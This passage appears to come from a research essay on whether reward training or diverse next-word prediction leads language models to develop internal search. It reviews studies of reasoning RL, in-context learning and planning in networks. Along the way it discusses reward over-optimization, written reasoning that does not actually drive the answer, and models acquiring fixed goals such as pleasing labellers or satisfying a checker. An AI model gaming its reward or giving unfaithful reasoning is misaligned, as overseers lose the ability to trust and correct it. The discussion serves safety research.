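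It would be surprising if 40 kilobytes of feedback could build a general search procedure in a network that had nothing like one. But Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, points out that reward training often produces large gains within a few hundred steps. He suggests this is because the few bits that rewards provide all concern success at the task, while most of what prediction teaches is irrelevant to it. He also thinks reward training works only on models that are already strong, since it can't supply enough information to teach a language. If he is right, rewards are more likely to make a model use search it can already do than to create search in a model that lacks it.

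When a model trains on its own outputs, its training data also includes its own mistakes. People usually delete their failed attempts before publishing a web page, so a predictor's training data has few examples of someone getting stuck and recovering. A model that can write before it answers can also propose an approach, find the flaw in it and try something else.

### Narrow tricks

One objection is that a narrow reward also lets a model succeed with tricks specific to the task. Hubinger and colleagues' budget model supports this objection, since search at run time adds little when a task has few kinds of instance.

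Early work on summaries supports this reply. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that their rewarded summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant opening material. The labelers liked the results, perhaps because they relied on simple rules, such as checking whether a summary contained errors. Copying is a good way to avoid errors and doesn't require comparing alternatives. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing too hard against their reward model produced summaries that people liked less, even as the predicted scores rose.

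Maths answers are harder to fake, but a reward for the final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models depend on their written reasoning by cutting it short and checking whether the answer changes. It concludes that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that the reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from it. A model might therefore write something that looks like a search but get its answer another way.

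Tricks become less useful as problems get harder and more varied. A model can't copy the answer to a new competition problem from the question. The reply is therefore strongest for summaries and easy, repetitive maths, and weakest for the hard problems that supporters of the view have in mind.

### Search in written reasoning

The first successful searches for answers to maths word problems took place outside the model. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a language model write a hundred candidate solutions to each problem, and a second network, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This was search in the narrow sense, run by an ordinary program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this work as a forerunner of today's methods, which also generate and evaluate many attempts, but then train the model to make successful reasoning more likely.

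By 2025, reward-trained models were doing much of this generating and checking within a single answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, started with similarly low scores. After the same reward training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 30%.

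Before the reward training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. During training, Qwen did both more often. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, which is search in the narrow sense, carried out in text.

The researchers then tested whether these habits caused the improvement. After brief training on worked examples that contained backtracking, Llama did about as well as Qwen under the same rewards. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the same habits. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens didn't help, so the extra length alone wasn't enough.

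When the examples showed four habits, training with rewards strengthened two of them, backtracking and checking, but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The weakened habits are closer to what Wentworth calls general-purpose search, so here a narrow reward selected for search in the narrow sense at the expense of a more general kind. Trying combinations is easy in a small puzzle, though, so the result may reflect Countdown more than rewards in general.

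In the last experiment, the researchers gave Llama more next-word training on text that contained backtracking and checking. They found these habits to be uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages, so they selected pages that contained them and had a model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers. After this training, Llama improved under rewards about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little. Next-word prediction can thus teach a model to search in writing if the text shows people searching, and rewards then make the model do so whenever it helps.

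### New reasoning, or better use of old reasoning

If prediction supplies the habits, it is natural to ask whether rewards add anything of their own. The standard test is to give a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Reward training might raise the first rate to 60% and reduce the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt would then rise from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve both almost every time, and the trained model would never solve the second.

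In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice when they compared models before and after reward training on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The originals could also already have produced the trained models' reasoning.

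Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The original model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The original had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23.

Later work has mostly supported the finding for released models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they came from, which could already reason at length. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from whether a model finished in time. When there were enough tokens, the trained models were more often right on problems that both could finish. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that seemed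 to belong to this group, only 3.5% still did after Yang resampled the models or read their answers.

In Yang's own training run, rewards halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually", and accuracy didn't fall on problems that the model finished both before and after training. So rewards don't always produce more written search. They may correct whichever problem the model starts with, whether it checks its work too rarely or hesitates too much.

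Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the improvement to individual words. Reward training had raised a small model's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. Inserting "Wait" and similar words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest, so it matters when a model reconsiders. Even so, the original model could write most of a correct solution itself when the trained model chose a few of the tokens.

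Ordinary reward training rarely teaches a model to solve new problems, because it needs some of the model's attempts to succeed. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group average. If two out of eight attempts are right, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens with problems beyond a model's current ability.

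They found problems near that boundary and trained the model on 20 worked solutions from a teacher before each round of rewards. After three rounds, the share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Ordinary reward training slightly reduced that share. This shows that a model can get past the boundary, but the teacher's solutions supplied at least some of the new reasoning.

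Experiments with invented data give more reason to think that rewards can create something new. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) first trained small models to predict the text of invented word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then rewarded correct answers to problems of various lengths. In testing, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the original lengths, rewards made a single attempt more likely to succeed but didn't increase the number of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, rewards increased that number by up to 42% when the rewarded problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

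They think this explains the disagreement, because researchers who find no new ability usually test on maths and programming, which web text covers heavily. New and improved abilities are also hard to tell apart in long problems. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve it about once in a thousand attempts, but raising its accuracy to 90% per step lets it succeed about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that rewards build new chains of reasoning by making simple steps more reliable.

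Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe came closest to directly comparing rewards with next-token prediction in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a network by next-token prediction to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter within a token limit too short for the harder cases. They trained one copy with a reward for ending on the right letter, and another by next-token prediction on only its own successful attempts. Both copies learned from their own outputs on the same problems, so they differed mainly in how the training used those outputs.

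The copy trained on its successes improved quickly, then plateaued. The rewarded copy overtook it and learned to solve problems that the original network couldn't solve in 1,024 attempts. It did this by combining rules into shortcuts. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it can reduce "bae" to "a" in one step. The copy trained on successes also tried shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules, because copying a successful attempt means copying its mistakes too. Training with rewards compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are common in failures.

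This is good evidence that rewards can produce new methods and needn't favour superficial tricks. But the new methods were shortcuts that replaced several steps with one. In Vendrov's terms they are heuristics, and the network used them because it had no room for all the steps. Hard problems and outcome rewards select for whatever method gets the answer within the limits, and that method may involve more search or less.

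### Making prediction a rewarded task

Next-word prediction and reward training differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have combined features of the two.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, proposes using rewards from the start of training. It argues that when text leaves out the reasoning behind it, a predictor can lower its error by learning surface patterns. Training on human games of Go has the same weakness, since a game record shows the moves but not the reasons for them.

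The researchers tested this on a small Go board. One agent learned only from rewards, a second copied strong human players, and others copied those players first and then trained on rewards. The reward-only agent beat the pure imitator in every game. Against the agents trained both ways, it won 66% of games when the penalty for drifting from what they had copied was mild, and 92% when it was stronger. The researchers accept that the two approaches could end up equally good with no penalty and unlimited training. The result therefore shows that staying close to imitation weakens play, but not that imitation permanently damages a model.

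In their second experiment, which is more relevant to written search, a language model had to choose which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. After reward training alone, it scored 93% on new questions. When it was trained first on questions paired with bare answers and then with rewards, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. The bare answers had taught it to reply at once, so it no longer wrote out the steps that rewards could have improved.

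Training a language model from scratch on rewards is still impractical, because random words almost never form a correct solution. The position paper suggests starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary, but acknowledges that what a model learns from them might not carry over to language.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the prediction task but had the model reason in writing about what comes next before predicting it. The model gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. After the words "go over some", for example, the trained model considered "examples", "steps" and "methods", and looked for evidence in the surrounding text. This closely resembles the search over continuations that Maxwell imagined inside GPT-3, except that it is written out where people can read it.

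On the easiest group of test tokens, the starting model scored 41.6% with ordinary prediction and only 3.3% when it tried to reason first. The training raised accuracy to 45.1%. So rewarding prediction can select for a kind of search that ordinary prediction doesn't. However, the starting model had already learned to reason from another model, and its new training text was competition maths with the easy tokens filtered out, so the experiment provides little evidence about generic text.

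Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, came closer to generic text by using academic papers, textbooks and web pages, and by starting from a model that hadn't trained on rewards. They rewarded a written thought $c$ by how much it improved the prediction of the next token $x$:

$$r(c) = \log p(x \mid \text{text}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{text}),$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't use the thought. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 1/100 to 1/2 earns 3.9, and a thought that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. On a set of maths and science tests, the model's average score rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. The same amount of ordinary next-word training raised it only to 30.9%.

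These experiments suggest that training on a broad task can also produce search. Ordinary prediction gives a model no chance to write before answering and no reward for writing something useful. A model that gets both the chance and the reward can learn to deliberate about web pages as well as maths problems.

### Written search and search in the layers

None of this is direct evidence of search inside a forward pass. When Qwen tries combinations of numbers, the search happens across many forward passes, as the model generates text and takes it back in as input. Each pass only has to produce the next token, and a network could do that with heuristics for proposing a sum, detecting that it is too high and trying again.

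Letting a model write out its reasoning may even reduce the pressure for internal search. A model trained on rewards can work through a problem in text, while a model predicting an answer that appears on a web page without any working has to do that work in its layers. So the fourth view is well supported for written search, but ordinary prediction of hard tokens may select at least as strongly for search within a single forward pass.

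Search could happen inside a model's network or in text the model writes for itself. Whether the second kind counts as mesa-optimization depends on whether the "system" in the 2019 definition includes that text. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure, and the text is outside the network. But a model that pursues a bad objective through written plans could do just as much harm as one that plans silently. Written plans are easier to monitor, at least when the model depends on them.

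Recent successes in mathematics can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training either. In 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems, some of which must have required a lot of search. But rewards for correct answers are a standard part of training reasoning models, as Yang notes, so the proofs don't show what next-word prediction alone would have produced.

### What the search would aim at

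If training produces a model that searches, how dangerous the model is depends mainly on its objective. The two kinds of training may differ more in the objectives they give a model than in how much search they produce.

The web contains speeches for both the prosecution and the defence, so a predictor that always aimed to get the defendant acquitted would predict the prosecution's speeches badly. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that people should distinguish a language model from the characters whose words it predicts. The model can simulate characters with any goals, and prediction doesn't require it to share them. If such a model searches, it has to take the goal from the text, so the search would be retargetable and the model would have no fixed goal about the world.

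*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people might use such a predictor safely. A user could describe a situation in which a careful researcher had solved some problem, and ask the model to predict what the researcher wrote. The paper warns that this could be dangerous even if the model had no goals of its own. If the model assigned the highest probability to a malicious AI having written the text, it would predict what that AI would write.

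Adam Scherlis's *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* (2023) objects that good predictions don't reveal what produces them. An actor can play every character convincingly while caring only about his career. Similarly, a network with a goal of its own might predict text well because doing so served that goal, and it would have the same training loss as a network without one. One argument for taking this possibility seriously is that predicting text requires more than a model of the world. The network also has to find the relevant part of the model and turn it into words, which in complicated cases might require general problem-solving with an objective that training hasn't fixed.

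Critics of this argument pointed out that the logit lens can read a prediction from an intermediate layer with only one simple calculation, so there is little sign of a difficult final stage where an actor might be at work. They thought a large collection of shallow patterns was more likely. This reply is reasonable for present architectures but less reassuring about networks that can run longer computations internally.

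A narrow reward makes a fixed goal more likely because a model can store in its parameters anything that stays the same throughout training. In Countdown, the target number changes from game to game, so the model has to read it from the prompt, but the reward always depends on reaching the target. In maths training, the stored goal might be to find the truth, to match the answer key or to write something that the checker accepts. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, all three earn the same reward, just as going to doors and going to red things did in the training mazes. For summaries, the goal might be to inform readers or to please the labellers, and the early experiments showed that these goals can lead to different summaries.

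Rewards carry little information, but that offers little protection against mesa-optimizers. Even if building a search procedure takes a lot of information, giving an existing one a fixed goal could take very little. In Wentworth's picture, the goal is an input to a general search procedure, so training would only have to hold that input constant.

Rewards might also work by selecting among characters that the predictor can already simulate. The opening "Alright" seems to do something like this, since it makes the original model write more like someone who is good at competition problems. After such training, the model would still be a predictor in most respects, but it would usually predict the same character. If that character searches for ways to earn the reward, its goal could be as persistent as one that training built from scratch, because the model would take on the character whatever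 the prompt was.

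## Does more varied training produce a more general method?

Suppose developers keep a network's size fixed and train it on more and more kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues' argument implies that separate heuristics for each kind will eventually take up too much of the network's capacity, and that one method for working out new cases will replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues' view implies a similar switch, but to a general method that fits patterns instead of planning. If Vendrov is right that networks are bundles of heuristics, the network might keep adding them, and its success on a new task would depend on how closely that task resembled an old one. Either outcome is compatible with the view that search comes from narrow rewards.

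Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so researchers have mostly trained networks on invented tasks, whose number they can control, and then tested the networks on tasks that weren't in the training data.

### From memorizing to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks out of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels in a new random way and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labeled 7. The network received a series of labeled images from one task and had to label the next image.

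The number of tasks an ordinary classifier could fit, seeing only one image at a time, grew in proportion to its size, as we would expect of a store of special cases. Transformers that saw the whole series behaved in three ways, depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, they memorized them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, they used the examples to recognize which training task they had been given, so they improved along the series, but only on tasks they already knew. With at least 8,192 tasks, they improved on new tasks too. Demski's distinction between locating a task and learning one therefore applies to these networks, and the number of training tasks determines which they do.

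The general method also worked on other images. A transformer trained only on scrambled digits learned to label scrambled pictures of clothing as accurately as one trained on clothing. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the digit-trained transformer got 73.7% right, compared with 70.3% for a network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent. The transformer did much worse on small colour photographs, getting 19% right where guessing would get 10%.

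Kirsch and colleagues found that the transition between phases was abrupt for individual networks. At around 6,000 tasks, training runs with different random starting points either memorized or generalized, with almost none in between.

Memory size predicted a network's success better than parameter count did. Memory here means how much information the network can carry forward from the examples, and in a transformer it grows with the length of the text. This fits the idea that a general learner stores what it has learned about a task in its activations, while a memorizer stores its tasks in its parameters.

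More variety could also stall training. The error typically stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one case, before dropping sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs were still on it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Making one way of labelling more common than the others removed the plateau, because the network could memorize the common case first and then generalize. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains many parts that are easy to memorize. If so, the unevenness of web text may help gradient descent reach a general method that it would not find if the variety were perfectly even.

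### A threshold in regression

The digit experiments don't show what rule the networks learned. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem where the best possible memorizing rule and the best possible general rule can both be written down. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and predicted the sum for a new input.

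With a single weight $w$, the memorizing predictor scores each of the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$ by how well it fits the examples, and averages them:

$$\hat w = \sum_m p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The general predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

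$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 come from a new task, $w = 2$. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on $w = 1$, the closer training task, and predicts 10 for an input of 10. Ridge regression gets $w = 10/5.25$ and predicts about 19, close to the true answer of 20. If the examples were instead 1 → 1 and 2 → 2, from the training task $w = 1$, the memorizing predictor would correctly predict 10 and ridge regression would predict about 9.5. The training objective therefore favours memorizing, however many tasks there are.

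The transformers closely matched the memorizing predictor with up to about 64 training tasks, and began to beat it on new tasks when trained on more. To find where the method changed, the researchers gave the networks more examples of the same tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this moved predictions towards the memorizing rule. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, above which extra training moved predictions towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error.

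The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is good evidence against a pure store of special cases, which would need a training task close to every new one, and therefore exponentially more tasks as the number of weights grew.

Smaller networks switched with fewer tasks, between 2,048 and 4,096, and making a small network deeper or wider raised the number it needed. Kirsch and colleagues, however, found that general learning needed a large network. These findings can both be true, because a network must be big enough to carry out the general method, but extra capacity beyond that makes memorizing easier. Making a model bigger without making its data more varied could therefore favour memorizing over the general method.

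### Why a general method can fade

Raventós and colleagues found that their small networks, when trained on too few tasks, approached ridge regression early in training and then drifted back towards memorizing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same pattern in several kinds of task. Networks trained on few tasks memorized immediately, those trained on a moderate number generalized and later memorized, and those trained on many often kept generalizing.

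In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind this. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain had its own table of probabilities. A network can predict any chain by counting. For example, if B has followed A six times out of eight, the network gives B a probability of about 3/4 after the next A. It can also recognize a chain from training and recall the stored table. This takes fewer symbols than counting but fails on new chains.

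With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks settled on recognition. Between about 94 and 7,000, they learned to count pairs of symbols and later switched to stored tables. Above 7,000 they seem to keep counting indefinitely, though that threshold is extrapolated from how long counting lasted in shorter runs. The duration grew with the inverse square of the distance from 7,000, so counting should last about twelve times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500.

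The two thresholds have different causes. The lower one depends on which circuit starts predicting well first, because that circuit gets most of the further training. When the researchers slowed the counting circuit's training, this threshold doubled, and when they sped up memorizing by giving the network each chain's identity, it rose tenfold. The upper threshold appears to come from a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve.

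Turnbull and Simon explain the fading without any competition between circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analysed kernel machines, which combine fixed functions of the input and never develop new internal features. Given the regression problem, these machines learn simple terms first. They start by predicting from the average training task. If that average is zero, the next term they learn is

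$$\hat y = \frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

where $x$ is the new input, $L$ the number of examples and $d$ the number of weights. This has the same form as the single gradient step that an attention layer can perform. It contains nothing about individual training tasks, so it works on new ones. Only later do the machines learn the finer terms that pull predictions towards the nearest training task. On this account, a network generalizes because it hasn't finished memorizing.

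If this is right, how the tasks are arranged should matter more than how many there are. The researchers trained a network with fixed features on only four tasks, evenly spread in three dimensions. It started to generalize after about a million samples and still hadn't memorized the tasks after a billion. They also trained ordinary transformers on 256 tasks and adjusted the tasks' higher-order statistics to be closer to those of a bell curve. The closer the match, the later the transformers began to memorize, and with the closest match they generalized throughout training.

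Raventós and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because training four times as long didn't change their threshold. But that is a weak test if memorizing can take more than a thousand times as many samples as generalizing, as it did with the four tasks.

Adding tasks to a training set of fixed size leaves fewer examples of each. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separated the two effects and found that the smaller amount of data per task causes the switch, rather than the number of tasks. Larger networks switched later, the widest at about 390 rare tasks and the narrowest at 32.

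Web text contains an enormous number of tasks that appear only a few times and some that appear constantly, such as completing a well-known quotation. The results above suggest that a language model will memorize the common tasks and use more general methods for the rare ones. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studied documents generated from hidden topics, which are a little closer to real text. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution again came first and later gave way to a specialized one. It lasted longer when there were more topics.

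The experiments support only part of the case for generic training, because each used a single family of tasks. Ten thousand regressions are many tasks on one subject, so a domain-specific objective with enough different problems might also cross the threshold. Within a family, the spread of tasks can matter more than their number. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that suitably diverse tasks let a network generalize to regions where the training distribution has zero probability. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the sharp transition persists when the training tasks have structure, so it doesn't depend on perfectly even variety.

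### Training on randomly generated data

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested something close to the most generic training possible. Bloem generated strings of characters by feeding random noise through small neural networks with random parameters, then trained a transformer to predict the next character. The transformer could have learned nothing from pure noise, but passing the noise through the networks adds structure, such as recurring characters, and some of that structure also occurs in real data.

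His theoretical argument comes from algorithmic complexity, the study of how short a program can produce a given piece of data. Suppose we pick a program $c$ at random with probability $p(c)$, and it produces the text $x$ with probability $p_c(x)$. The overall probability of the text is

$$m(x) = \sum_c p(c)\,p_c(x) \;\ge\; p(c)\,p_c(x),$$

since the sum includes every program's term. Taking logarithms gives

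$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_c(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(c)}.$$

Suppose the program that produced a text comes up once in a million draws. A predictor that matches the mixture then needs at most 20 more bits to encode the text than that program would, however long the text is. This holds even if the predictor has never seen real data.

The guarantee is weak for language because a program that captured English well would be very long. A random draw would almost never produce it, and the extra bits could exceed the length of any ordinary document. If training on random data helps with English, it probably helps through simpler patterns. For example, Bloem notes that a character's frequency at the start of a string is a reasonable guide to its frequency at the end.

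He trained on about 20 million random strings and then tested the model, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. For comparison, he fitted a Markov model, which predicts from the last few characters, to the same preceding text. The trained model did substantially better, and larger models did better still. The model failed at some simple invented tasks, such as predicting strings in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse. When trained further on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system, it reached about the same accuracy as a network trained only on that data, but needed roughly a million fewer examples of it.

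This model had no chance to memorize English, so its success on Wikipedia must come from regularities common to many kinds of data and from what it learned from the preceding text. That supports the view that variety can select for learning from the prompt. But the gains were modest, and later work suggests that undirected variety is an inefficient way to get them.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), one network wrote programs that generated training data for another, the learner. The first network earned rewards for programs whose output extended what the learner had recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would have encouraged it to add random characters. With more computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music, though it had trained on none of them. Progress was much slower when the programs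 came from a fixed random distribution, even though that distribution could in principle produce the same programs.

Artificial data can also prepare a network for ordinary text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on grids of cells that change according to a random rule, with a new rule for each sequence. To predict a sequence well, a model has to infer the rule from what it has seen so far. After 164 million tokens of this training, the models learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast. The training helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of real text did. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which also copy and compare earlier material in the experiments on learning from the prompt.

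### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

To check whether a model trained on real text has learned a general method, researchers can change a familiar task. For example, 14 + 15 is 29 in ordinary arithmetic but 31 in base eight. A model with a general method for addition should manage both, while one that relies on remembered sums will do much better at the ordinary version. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes an early study that compared common tasks with altered versions and concluded that models of that time often reasoned less well than their scores on the common tasks suggested.

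*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a short, unfinished note from 2026, generalizes this idea. It claims that a language model can do a task if something close enough to it appeared in training, and fails otherwise. Its example is "chmess", chess with slightly different rules. A person who is good at one game should be nearly as good at the other, but the theory predicts that a language model will be far better at chess. Under this theory, a task's rarity matters more, relative to its difficulty, for models than for people.

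The note makes an exception for rare requests that a model can split into common tasks. Few documents ask for the product of 132 and 832 followed by the capital of Bolivia, for example, but each half is a common task. This exception makes the theory more plausible but also much weaker. The ability to split up unfamiliar problems is itself general, and it is a large part of what Wentworth means by general-purpose search. The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in 2026 had no known solutions to look up, but a defender of the theory could say that every step of each proof resembled something familiar. Almost any result fits the theory unless someone measures how similar a problem is to the training data before seeing whether a model solves it.

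Others have raised similar objections to broader claims like this one. *Against LLM Reductionism* says that people mean different things when they say a model is "just" searching a lookup table, and that the phrase wrongly suggests nothing interesting happens inside. Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* argues that if models only repeated memorized patterns, researchers who looked inside would basically find a lookup table, and they don't. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* lists past arguments that neural networks couldn't learn something important, going back to a 1960s proof about single-layer networks.

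These criticisms are effective against the claim that a model is literally a lookup table, but less effective against the weaker claim that models handle altered tasks worse than familiar ones. That claim has to be tested by experiment.

### Sudden switches during training

Wen, Wu and colleagues tested models at many points during next-word training (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026). They wrote questions for which a shallow pattern and the intended method give different answers.

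| What makes the shallow answer tempting | Question | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers so far were 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Every answer so far was 83 | Find *a* if −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
| The examples label good reviews negative and bad ones positive | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Earlier claims were as true as they sounded | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | No | Yes |
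| A quick subtraction seems to work | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The models switched back and forth between shallow answers and intended ones during training. On the subtraction test, a version of OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call this mode-hopping, and they found it in all their tests.

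They ruled out several mundane explanations. Scores on ordinary versions of such tasks stayed stable, so the models could still subtract. The hops also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to each answer, so they weren't an artefact of marking answers as either right or wrong. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging the parameters from five points in training reduced the hopping but didn't remove it.

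Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which ones win. As evidence, they continued training a model on selected data and could keep it giving either general or shallow answers. They also found that the larger model gave general answers more often, while a 7-billion-parameter version stayed near zero on some tests throughout.

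The variety of the training data can't explain the hops, because the researchers used only the stage of training in which the documents came in random order from one fixed mixture. Varied data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use its general method, even after trillions of tokens. Unlike the hops, the fading in small networks went in one direction. A model also doesn't switch methods on every task at once. Two tests that both reversed the labels on film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across training.

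*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes a more gradual change. It traced the paths that examples take through a language model made of many specialized parts, and found that the model kept developing structures that examples could share after the training error had levelled off. This is compatible with mode-hopping, because a model could be building more general circuits overall while a particular prompt still triggers a shallow one.

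The hops have practical effects. Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one from a point in training where it did well on their tests and one from slightly later, where it did badly. After the same further training on maths, the earlier version scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. If developers start reward training from whatever model they have when next-word training ends, the general methods that rewards can strengthen may depend partly on when they stopped.

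### General methods that don't search

A method that works on new tasks doesn't have to be a search. In the Markov-chain experiments, the general method was counting, carried out by an induction head. In the regression experiments, it behaved like ridge regression, which is a formula. Sourbut made this objection to Wentworth's definition of search, and the networks trained on varied tasks in these experiments learned something very close to Sourbut's example.

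The memorizing predictor for regression works only on old tasks, but its abstract rule is closer to search in the narrow sense than the general one, since its formula scores every stored task against the examples before combining them. Gibson and colleagues' memorizing networks, however, didn't seem to go through their stored chains one at a time. They averaged information about pairs of symbols into a single summary, which later layers used to retrieve the right table. When the researchers swapped in the summary from another chain, the network predicted as if its input came from that chain.

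These experiments couldn't have shown that variety selects for search, because all their tasks had good solutions that don't involve search. A fairer test would vary tasks for which no short formula is known, such as finding routes through new mazes or winning from unfamiliar board positions. It would also keep the network's size and the amount of data per task fixed. Even if the network solved new mazes, it might have learned very good rules of thumb rather than compared routes, so the experimenters would also have to examine its internal computation.

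## Do language models search or plan internally?

Researchers have begun looking for plans inside trained networks, often by having the networks write rhyming verse. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It might have selected "rabbit" before starting the line and written towards it, or it might have written the first six words without having selected an ending and then found one that rhymed. Both methods can produce the same text, so the researchers had to look at the network's activations to tell which one it used.

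### A ladder of evidence

Findings about activations differ in how much they show. In this table, each finding is usually harder to establish than the one above it.

| Finding | What it would look like in the couplet |
|---|---|
| A later word is decodable from the activations | An experimenter can predict "rabbit" from the activations at the end of the first line |
| Changing the representation changes the output | Suppressing "rabbit" makes the line end differently |
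| The network represents several alternatives | "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active |
| The network compares them against a goal | It scores both for rhyme and sense, and drops the worse one |
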